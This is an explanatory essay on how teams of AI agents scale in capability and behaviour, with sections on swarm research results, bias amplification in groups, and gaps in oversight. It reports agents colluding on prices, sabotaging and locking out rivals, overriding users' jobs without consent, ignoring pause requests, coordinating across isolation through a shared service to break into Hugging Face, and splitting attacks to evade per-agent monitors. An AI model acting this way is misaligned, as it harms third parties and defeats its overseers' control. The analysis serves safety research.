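OpenAI's researchers also intervened several times. A separate group of nearly 100 agents had taken about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It switched them to a further trained version of the model when one became available. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. The winning group received such guidance. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous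 but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

The result doesn't show how much the swarm's size contributed. The improved model, the Euler solution and the shared insights may have mattered as much as the number of agents. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of agents whose ideas ended up in the proof.

A large swarm could have succeeded without any benefit from communication. Suppose a group of 100 agents had a 5% chance of solving the problem. If 100 such groups worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be more than 99%. The swarm would then have succeeded because it made many attempts, and each additional attempt adds less to the chance of success.

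Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents mostly increases speed and does much less to make harder problems solvable. The Navier–Stokes proof counts somewhat against this view, since the problem had been open for about 90 years, but doesn't refute it, because a smaller group with the same model and more time might also have found the proof. The Euler result makes that possibility more plausible, although OpenAI had considered the Euler problem easier.

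OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens trying to solve all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. Its announcement reports solutions to two problems, Navier–Stokes and Euler. Counting only the tokens that produced these solutions would overstate the whole effort's output per token, because it would leave out the tokens used on failed attempts.

### What a run would have to publish

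To settle the exponent for large swarms, a company would have to run the test for superlinear scaling at four or five team sizes, such as 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 agents. Along with the results, it would have to publish:

- the exact model version, tools and starting material;
- the number of agents working at each point, including any reviewers and subagents;
- the tokens agents read as well as those they wrote, with failed runs included;
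- the difficulty of each result and the time at which an agent found it;
- the output of independent agents with the same search area and total budget as the largest team.

The precision of the estimate depends most on the range of team sizes. Suppose 10 agents find 20 vulnerabilities and the true exponent, β, is 1.15. If the largest team has 100 agents, random variation in the counts alone gives the estimate of β a margin of error of about ±0.20, which is too wide to rule out linear growth (β = 1). With 1,000 agents, the margin falls to about ±0.10, which is just narrow enough to rule it out. In practice, the margins would be wider because agents that share ideas can all succeed or fail together. Repeated runs at each team size would show how much wider.

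Anthropic's vulnerability search suits such a series because it produces many results that an arbiter can check and count. The two Fermat runs could measure only how quickly a team finishes a fixed job. For research problems like Navier–Stokes, OpenAI would need a large set of unsolved problems of similar difficulty and have to report how many each size of swarm solved with the same allowance per agent.

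## Whether the conditions found in cities hold for AI agents

Until a company publishes such a series of runs, we can ask whether agents work under the conditions that seem to make large cities productive. The urban models attribute the extra output per person to more useful contacts or a wider range of skills. Some of the urban figures also reflect skilled people moving to large cities.

### The case for collective intelligence, and an objection

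Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect billions of people and far more agents to form a kind of society, with "intelligence growing like a city". They argue that advanced AI will not be a single machine that improves itself until it surpasses everyone.

Part of the argument is historical. Language let people build on knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond one lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand the economy the accounts supported. Agents could extend this sequence because they can copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and combine the results. A copy that meets a hard subproblem can start its own group and dissolve it afterwards.

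The other part comes from research on single models. Evans and Agüera y Arcas had found, with colleagues, that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate in their written reasoning, with questions and corrections from different perspectives. Prompting a model to debate in this way more often raised its accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made such debates more common.

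None of this shows that output per agent rises with the number of agents. The source cited for the comparison with a city is an 1857 essay by the philosopher Herbert Spencer, not data on urban growth. The findings on internal debate could even weaken the case for large teams, since a model whose reasoning already includes debate may gain less from other agents.

Petter Holme, a network scientist, objects in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* that groups also make people collectively stupid. He gives the example of science, where returns on investment have diminished. The forces that make groups smarter and the forces that make them more stupid may now be roughly in balance, in which case agents trained on human knowledge could get stuck where people did. The debates in which agents abandoned correct minority answers show one way that groups become more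 stupid.

Holme also warns against drawing any conclusions about AI agents from human society, because developers may optimise agents into something quite unlike people. That is a good reason to check each urban condition separately.

### Contacts and their cost

Agents have no distance to travel, and a developer can let any agent message any other, so possible contacts can grow with the team far more easily than in a city. But reading the messages uses tokens and fills the agents' limited context windows. Moonshot AI's announcement of a 100-agent swarm for Kimi, its AI assistant, describes a similar problem for a single agent that surveys a hundred companies. As the window fills, the software replaces earlier material with summaries, which lose information and make later reasoning worse. Messages from a hundred teammates can also fill an agent's window.

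Developers could make coordination easier by training agents to cooperate. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted that this training would replace elaborate prompts for organising agents. Zarov and colleagues have since trained a model in this way, but the number of pairs in direct contact still grew only roughly in proportion to the size of the team. Agents can be given more contacts, but no one has shown that the number of useful contacts per agent keeps rising in large swarms.

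### Variety of knowledge

Agents now fall furthest short of people in variety. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of a model also lack variety, however capable the model is.

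Developers can add some variety by mixing models. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports that a combination of three models from different companies did better than any of them alone on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. But on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities, no mixture significantly beat copies of the most accurate model.

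Different information can also make copies behave differently. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes the work of Clement Pang, who built an open-source system for coordinating large numbers of agents. In his experience, agents that reviewed code without having seen the discussion behind it regularly noticed an option that the original agent had never considered.

Trammell expects that further training will eventually make teams of agents more varied than human teams, because developers can alter artificial neural networks much more freely than brains. That seems possible, but variety helps only if the agents remain competent.

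### Learning that persists

People in a city keep what they learn at work and take it to their next job. An agent's underlying model usually doesn't change while the agent works, so whatever the agent learns is lost when its context is cleared, unless it writes it down. In Pang's system, agents share specifications, logs and research stored outside their context windows. When a long-running agent has nearly filled its context window, it passes what it knows to a new agent and stops. The shared graph in the first Fermat run served a similar purpose.

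Agents can already share persistent knowledge through files, but written notes are a poor substitute for experience if agents don't find them or read them in time. Developers could also train skills into a model. Every new copy would then have them, whereas each generation of people has to go to school again.

### Skilled members and competition

London attracts talented engineers from elsewhere, but a swarm can't attract better agents this way. Its developer can replace every member with a better model at once. This raises output at every team size, so it raises Y₀, the output of a group of one, and need not change the exponent β. However, developers may reserve their best models for their largest projects. A comparison of existing teams would then overestimate β, for much the same reason that the movement of talented people to large cities inflates the urban exponent.

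Competition also works differently in a city, where rival firms try different ideas and customers decide which ones survive. A swarm usually has one owner and one goal, so a developer has to create any rivalry deliberately. Pang's system pairs an agent that writes a specification with another that only criticises it. Evans and colleagues treat conflict between agents as a resource and propose institutions modelled on courts, in which an agent's role matters more than its identity.

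A market could also allocate scarce equipment among agents. In *Import AI 475*, Clark (2026) describes Google DeepMind's proposal for a market in which AI scientists would propose and run experiments. The proposal's premise is that laboratories and physical tests will be scarcer than promising ideas.

Less competition may also have benefits. AI models presumably won't leave to found a rival company, as human researchers sometimes do, and Trammell notes that some economic models predict much faster technological progress as a result.

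### Do more agents solve harder problems?

Naam argues that adding agents mainly increases speed, drawing on two charts of how much intelligence, meaning the ability to solve harder problems, the extra agents add. One chart covers up to 100 agents and the other up to a billion. Both compare curves based on experiments with the curves assumed in models of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The curves based on experiments are much lower, by many orders of magnitude at a billion agents.

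The size of that gap depends heavily on the choice of curve. Naam sets each curve's gain from one to ten agents equal to 1, so the curves no longer show how large that first gain was. The table scales three simple curves in the same way.

| Curve | Gain at 100 agents | Gain at a billion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Same gain from every tenfold increase | 2.0 | 9 |
| Output grows as N^0.3 | 3.0 | about 500 |
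| Output grows as N^0.5 | 4.2 | about 14,600 |

The first two curves would be hard to tell apart in a noisy experiment with 100 agents, but at a billion agents they differ more than fiftyfold. A billion is also about 33,000 times the number of agents in the 30,000-agent swarm that formalised a textbook. The second chart therefore mostly shows what each formula implies and is weak evidence of what a billion agents would do. The choice of measure also matters, because accuracy has a ceiling and research progress doesn't.

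Naam acknowledges that data are scarce and that the diminishing returns may change. Naam's underlying claim seems right for identical agents working independently, because extra attempts help only if each agent has some chance of success. Agents that build on each other's partial results can succeed at tasks that none of them could do alone, as some of the teams that Zou tested did.

Noah Smith, whose blog republished the essay, found the argument persuasive but wasn't sure how much it matters while the underlying models are improving so quickly. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) is more optimistic about multi-agent systems. Some systems now keep improving when they use more computing on a task than they ever did in training, and Tillman expects better ways of scaling teams to extend these gains. This forecast doesn't settle how steeply returns to extra agents diminish.

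### The parallelisation exponent

Economists who study research often assume that the rate of research progress grows as N^λ, where N is the number of researchers. λ is the scaling exponent β when the output is research progress. They usually set λ below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many researchers.

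Trammell explains why research differs from ordinary production. Two identical factories make twice as many cars as one, but two teams that make the same discovery add only one discovery.

The philosopher Toby Ord has applied λ to agents. In Clark's summary, Ord found that using ten times as many agents is worth as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, so λ is about 0.5 to 0.7. If that held over a wider range, a thousand times as many agents would be worth 27 to 125 times as many tokens.

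In one example, a swarm of four agents needed twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. Ord concludes, much as Naam does, that the main reason to use a swarm is speed. But Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, because faster research raises the chance of an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing improvement in AI.

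Progress also depends on how hard the remaining discoveries are. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, the economic growth rate is proportional to the amount of research. But as *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* recounts, Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers had grown enormously while the growth rate had not risen. For example, sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes 18 times as much research input as in 1971, according to figures cited in EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*.

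A simple equation separates the two effects. If A is the level of technology, then

dA/dt = cN^λA^(1−h)

The growth rate of technology, A, is cN^λA^(−h), where c is a constant and h measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each percentage gain in technology therefore takes more effort as A rises. This weakens Holme's example, because science could yield less per researcher even if larger groups think just as well as smaller ones.

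### Limits on parallel research

A power law with λ below 1 still has no upper limit. At λ = 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast. Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there are, they can't double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

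Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Beyond it, extra researchers add nothing until "parallelization technology" improves, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide work and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the limit by allowing many tests at once, and software that coordinates agents raises it for AI research. Switching from people to agents might also raise it sharply, since agents can share code and records without years of training, but Trammell expects this to be a one-time gain.

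Some steps also have to happen in sequence. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates research as a graph of about 723 steps in 17 layers, where each step can start only after the earlier steps it builds on are complete. Chai based the graph on two real searches for better ways to train AI models, one for language and one for images. The deepest steps take ten times as long as the first. With average step lengths, doing every step one at a time takes roughly 30 times as long as doing the longest chain of dependent steps, so even an unlimited number of agents could finish only about 30 times as fast as one agent.

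A swarm that needs only the best result also has to work through most of the chain. In the two real searches, the best training method lay 94% and 92% of the way down the graph.

Tasks that still need people create another limit, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a formula for it. Suppose AI can do a share f of research tasks and has unlimited computing, while L people do the rest. Research capacity can't exceed

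L / (1−f)^(1/(1−η))

The elasticity η, here below 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. With 90% of tasks automated and η = 0.5, capacity can reach at most 100 times what the people could achieve alone. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, η is 0 and the limit is 10 times, as in Amdahl's law when 90% of the work can be parallelised.

Naam cites figures that suggest such bottlenecks already exist. Token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1 for experiments relative to tokens, although some of the tokens may have gone into designing better experiments.

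### Acceleration without superlinear output

Progress can speed up even if each extra agent adds less than the one before, because discoveries can improve the agents. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces this idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design an even better machine. Discoveries can also increase the number of agents. For example, if a new algorithm halves the computing each agent needs, twice as many can run on the same chips.

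Suppose the number of agents, N, rises in proportion to the quality of the algorithms, A. The equation for research then becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λ − h)

The growth rate rises whenever λ is greater than h. The table shows this for λ = 0.6, where doubling the number of agents raises the rate of progress by only about 52%.

| h | Growth rate when A is 10 times as high | Growth rate when A is 100 times as high |
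|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | × 1.58 | × 2.51 |
| 0.6 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 |
| 0.8 | × 0.63 | × 0.40 |

With h = 0.4, the exponent on A is 1.2. If A initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year, the equation makes A infinite after about 7.2 years. Real limits would prevent this, but growth can accelerate even if λ never exceeds 1.

Economists can estimate from past growth whether λ exceeds h. When the growth rate is constant, A grows λ/h times as fast as the research effort behind it. If algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, λ exceeds h, and automating the research should make progress accelerate. Naam tentatively estimates that the feedback is five to ten times too weak to cause this acceleration.

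Trammell argues that past growth alone can't settle the question, because the limit on parallel work may have mattered little when there were few researchers. If that limit rises at least as fast as the number of automated researchers, an explosion follows as in the usual models. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when adding agents stops helping.

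Runaway growth in a city requires something different. The 2007 growth equation of Bettencourt and colleagues is

Y₀N^β = RN + E(dN/dt)

Here R is the cost of maintaining a resident and E the cost of adding one. For β below 1, the population levels off at

N = (Y₀/R)^(1/(1−β))

For β above 1, the same formula gives the size a city must exceed before its growth can accelerate. In a city far above that size, maintenance costs hardly matter. If it starts with a growth rate of g, the equation gives an infinite population after a time of

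1 / ((β−1)g)

At β = 1.15 and 2% growth a year, a city would reach that point in about 333 years. A city with ten times as many people would grow by 2.8% a year and reach it in about 236 years. Each innovation resets the equation, but with a larger population, so the next one has to come sooner.

The same equation can describe a swarm that spends its earnings on running and adding copies of one model. With β = 0.6, the swarm would stop growing once its output only covered its running costs. But if the agents found a way to double Y₀, the size at which the swarm levels off would rise 5.7-fold. The innovations that reset growth come from outside the urban equation, but agents that do AI research can produce them themselves, so their progress can accelerate even with a scaling exponent well below 1.

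## How group behaviour changes with the number of agents

Adding agents can change what a group decides as well as how much it produces, even when every agent runs on the same model with the same instructions. So tests on one agent or a small team may not predict what a large group will do.

### Groups that agree on a word

The clearest evidence comes from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, August 2026), which simulated groups of agents playing a naming game. Each turn, two randomly paired agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five encounters but don't know that they belong to a larger group. Nothing rewards the whole group for agreeing, but it usually ends up with a shared word.

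The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, and every agent in a group ran on the same model. It tested eleven word pairs on which language models were likely to be biased, such as "her" and "his".

Running thousands of agents directly would have cost too much, so Flint and colleagues simulated large groups instead. With two words and five remembered encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to pick each word for every possible memory, then looked up these probabilities in the simulations. The results closely matched runs with the actual models.

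In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. The examples here held for both Llama and GPT-4o:

- **Amplified:** agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups settled on "Mexican" more often than that leaning alone would suggest.
- **Created:** agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- **Reversed:** agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups tended to settle on "gay".

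The direction could also depend on the model. The four models had nearly identical initial preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Phi and Qwen agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

For every model and word pair, larger groups settled on the favoured word more reliably. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was 2 for Llama with "short" and "tall", but around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

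### From individual preference to group outcome

A group can reverse its members' preference because agents react to what happened in earlier encounters. Suppose that, in a simplified game, agents choose between words A and B and remember only their last encounter. Before it has any memory, an agent picks A 40% of the time, so it prefers B. After a match, it repeats its word, and after a mismatch, it picks A 60% of the time.

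With two agents, both first choose A 16% of the time, both choose B 36% of the time, and they differ 48% of the time. When they differ, they keep trying until they agree, and they settle on A in 69% of those cases. The pair therefore settles on A about 49% of the time (0.16 + 0.48 × 0.69) and on B slightly more often, in line with the individual preference.

In a very large group, random variation hardly matters. If a share x of agents picks A in one round, the share in the next round is

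x² + 2x(1−x) × 0.6

The first term covers agents who matched on A, and the second covers the 60% of mismatched agents who pick A next. Starting from 40%, the share choosing A rises to 45%, 50% and 55% over three rounds and reaches 98% after 20. A large group therefore ends up with A, even though its members initially preferred B. Testing agents one at a time, with empty memories, would reveal only that initial preference.

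Flint and colleagues apply the same method, called mean-field theory, to the full set of memories. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

Here P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The equation shows whether agreement on a word can last. In the simplified game, when nearly all agents use B, the number using A grows by 20% each round, so agreement on B breaks down. Agreement on A lasts, because the number using B shrinks by 20% each round when nearly all agents use A.

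For most models and word pairs, agreement on the favoured word was stable. Agreement on the other word was sometimes stable too, and the starting point then decided which word the group agreed on. With "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable for Llama, which explains why its large groups kept using both.

### Why size makes groups predictable

Random variation shrinks as a group grows. When N agents each choose between two words at random, the share that picks one of them typically differs from 50% by about 50/√N percentage points. Suppose interaction also pulls the group towards one word by a constant 10 points, and the group settles on that word unless random variation in the other direction exceeds 10 points. The table compares this rough calculation with the results for GPT-4o on "White" and "African".

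| Agents | Typical random variation | Calculated chance of "African" | Chance in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 points | 64% | 60% |
| 10 | 16 points | 74% | 72% |
| 100 | 5 points | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 100% | 100% |

A pull of 10 points is only a value that fits these results, but the match suggests that agents need not behave differently in larger groups. A small bias that is hard to notice among three agents can determine the outcome among a thousand.

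*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) put Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500 and measured how an agent's opinion depended on how many others held it. The majority's influence stayed about the same or rose slightly with group size, while the agents' own bias towards one opinion tended to weaken. Large groups may therefore be at least as likely as small ones to get stuck on an opinion their members would not choose alone.

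### Agents that work for different people

In many real settings, agents serve different users whose requests compete. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in four simulated environments. In each, they compared a single agent that served all users (a coordinator) with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a token budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four developers wanted their code merged before a release deadline but had to share one or two test machines. In the third, patients urgently needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. In the fourth, 4 to 16 people placed a joint food order or booking, and one of them made a specific request.

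Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four cases. In the joint orders and bookings, the coordinator met the specific request about twice as often as the teams did. The table gives the results for the other three cases as a share of the best achievable outcome.

| Environment | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
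| Code release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The effect of team size was clearest for the token budget. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted on the jobs fell from 66% to 10%, and the number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, but the number of active agents rose from about 3.3 to 4. Larger teams also scored lower, which the researchers linked to less participation, later starts and tokens used on jobs that never finished.

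This is weaker evidence for an effect of size than the naming game provides, because the larger teams also had different jobs and budgets. But the inactivity fits the researchers' explanation that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most.

Interference with other users' jobs varied more by model. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back these jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so judging a system only on total output could reward agents for overriding other people's wishes.

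Messages did not reliably prevent these failures. In the joint orders and bookings, the agent that completed the order had been sent the specific request in 94% to 99% of cases, but the request was in its context window in only 47% to 67%. In the other cases, the agent completed the order before the message reached it. At the clinic, for four of the five models, agents that could share patient notes but not message each other did at least as well as agents with messaging. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without messaging and 69.5% with it.

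### Fixes for teams with several users

The changes that helped differed between environments. In the token budget environment, adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own raised scores at every team size. When the lead agent was told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

Teams working on the code release reached 97% of the best achievable value when every agent knew the release manager's priorities and a lead dropped the least important change. Clinic teams improved to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5 after the researchers told agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish each booking before ending the call.

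A lead made almost no difference to joint orders, but software that blocked an agent from completing an order until it had read its messages did help. When the researchers reran previously failed orders with this block, 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs and 62.3% of the Sonnet 5 runs honoured the request. Without the block, the figures were 45.5% and 30.3%.

However, the teams that beat the coordinator had an advantage. Leads on the token budget were told to put tokens where they did the most good, while the coordinator only had to do its best for everyone. In the code release, the coordinator did not know the manager's priorities. The fixes therefore show that teams can recover much of their lost performance, but not that a well-organised team is better than a coordinator with the same instructions.

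### Behaviour observed in groups but not compared across sizes

In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic found further problems in groups of agents. The experiments do not show whether these problems get worse as groups grow, though in some cases simple arithmetic suggests what to expect.

In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests, or about one in 20,500. If every agent sends requests at the same rate and capacity stays fixed, doubling the number of agents halves the share accepted. A large number of agents can therefore overload a shared service even if each is harmless alone.

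Another experiment tested price competition among three to eight selling agents with the same costs. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When agents had no direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Economic theory predicts that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows. Suppose N sellers share the profit equally, and one that undercuts the others takes all the profit for one round before a price war ends it. If profit in the next round is worth δ times as much as profit now, keeping to the agreement pays only if

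δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight. Copies of one model may collude more easily than these thresholds imply, because they tend to make the same choices without negotiating.

In the failed votes described earlier, the decisive facts were scattered among the agents. Anthropic compares these agents to people in groups, who often don't mention facts that only they know, or drop them once the others seem to agree. Making agents trust each other more would not fully solve this, because some reports may be false. In a separate test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. When the lying agent lied most often, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

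The most serious conflicts arose when three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another's work. Some locked the others out of the system.

Each model was run 120 times, and the outcomes depended strongly on the model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled, while runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly settled within two hours, though not always peacefully. Mythos agents sometimes locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set.

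A truce required every agent to agree, so a high truce rate among three agents may not carry over to a large group. If the agents decided independently, a 98% truce rate among three would mean each had about a 99.3% chance of agreeing. A hundred such agents would all agree only about half the time. Agents running on the same model would probably not decide independently, so the actual rate for a hundred could be much higher.

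In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) found that agents working in teams on software and consulting tasks were less likely than single agents to check the whole system for safety problems, and more likely to ignore or excuse problems they noticed. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety did. A lead had a similar benefit for the token budget, since in both cases one agent became responsible for something the others had neglected.

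Interaction can also improve decisions. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) studied more than 10,000 communities of agents and found that communication made them more accurate on mathematics questions. On political statements, which have no correct answer to guide the discussion, group opinion often shifted to the political right.

### How far the findings apply to deployed systems

The naming game supports the general claim that large groups can turn a small bias into a nearly certain outcome. Its exact thresholds probably won't carry over to deployed systems, because the models are now old, every agent could meet every other, and each group used only one model. A swarm divided into separate teams might settle on several conventions instead of one. Outcomes also became more predictable as groups grew in a conversational version of the game, where agents gave short reasons for their choices,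 but Flint and colleagues have not yet tested this version as widely. They use "misalignment" to mean that a group departs from its members' preferences, which need not harm anyone.

The environments in *Worse Together* are closer to everyday use, since people's agents already share codebases and food orders. But the researchers simulated the users and designed the scenarios so that their requests would conflict, so we can't infer from the sizes of the gaps how often real teams would fail. Larger tests also take a lot of compute, since running each of 74 scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens.

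Anthropic based the experiment with incompatible tasks on behaviour it had seen in real use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that real incidents have confirmed earlier warnings, and that a group of agents may lack safety properties that each member has. These incidents show that groups can cause harm outside tests, but not how the risk changes with the number of agents. The largest teams in *Worse Together* had 52 agents, far fewer than OpenAI's Navier–Stokes swarm.

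## What oversight must cover when capability comes from interaction

Developers usually test a new model one agent at a time, and laws often apply to models based on how much computing was used to train them. Neither approach measures what a large group of agents can do together.

### How groups escape model-level tests

Suppose a company tests a model before release by giving one agent a set of dangerous tasks. The agent fails, so the company adds only light safeguards. A customer then connects a thousand copies of the agent, which divide the tasks and share what they find. The group might be able to complete the tasks, but the company doesn't test again because the model hasn't changed.

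Laws that set a threshold on training compute leave the same gap. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Neither threshold depends on how many agents run on the model or how much computing those agents use.

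Under the EU rules, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. But neither the rules nor the code sets a number of agents above which a developer must test again.

Adding the compute used to run a model to its training total would not close the gap. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to write one token. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model used a trillion parameters for each token, writing 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10^23 operations, or about a fortieth of the EU threshold. Reading tokens would add to this. But even a swarm that resolves a famous open problem can use far less compute than training a large model, so a threshold for groups would need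 its own scale.

Company frameworks also start from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company's risk assessment begins with capability tests of individual models. Its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depend on what a model would enable people to do. Anthropic also considers how heavily people rely on its models and which sensitive assets the models can reach. Another threshold is dramatic acceleration of AI research. A swarm could push the company over it, because acceleration depends on the combined effect of all the agents at work.

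According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its more capable Astra models, the rule covers all work with tools. The rule still depends on the model's capability, so it is the same for one agent as for a thousand.

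### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI introduced this rule after some of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Each had its own task, and OpenAI intended to keep most of them apart, but they used a shared internal software service as a message board.

OpenAI's technical report dates the board to 8 July and the compromise of parts of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. The report calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation.

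Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

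The investigators concluded that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. OpenAI also judged that pooling work and computing power took the agents well beyond what any one of them might have achieved. Testing a single agent cannot reveal two of the behaviours that appeared in the group. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others, and one agent became a coordinator, sending about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

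This is good evidence that the message board increased what the agents could do, but it doesn't give a scaling exponent. No one ran the same agents for the same time without the board. The agents also wasted effort by interfering with each other's work and sometimes ignoring requests to pause.

A simple model shows why sharing can matter so much. Suppose each agent has a chance q of finding a way around some restriction. If N agents work separately, qN of them find it on average. If they share a board, a single discovery is enough for everyone, and the expected number of agents that can get around the restriction is

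N[1 − (1−q)^N]

With q = 1 in 1,000, the results are as follows.

| Agents | Working separately | Sharing a board |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 632 |

As long as qN is small, the number grows roughly as N², so this kind of risk can grow faster than the number of agents even if useful output does not. A company that tested 30 agents one at a time would have a 97% chance of seeing none of them succeed. Copies of one model tend to try the same things, so the chance that any of them finds a way around is lower than the formula assumes. But once one copy finds a way, the others can usually repeat it.

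### Harm that no single agent shows

The Cooperative AI Foundation's review of 26 August 2026 discusses the Hugging Face incident and two others. The UK AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out.

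The spying campaign is the clearest example of a group whose danger is hard to see by looking at each member separately. An agent given one harmless-looking subtask may have no reason to refuse it, and that agent's work alone contains nothing that should trigger a monitor. The review cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring agents one at a time fails against attacks divided this way. A monitor for groups therefore has to combine the records of several agents.

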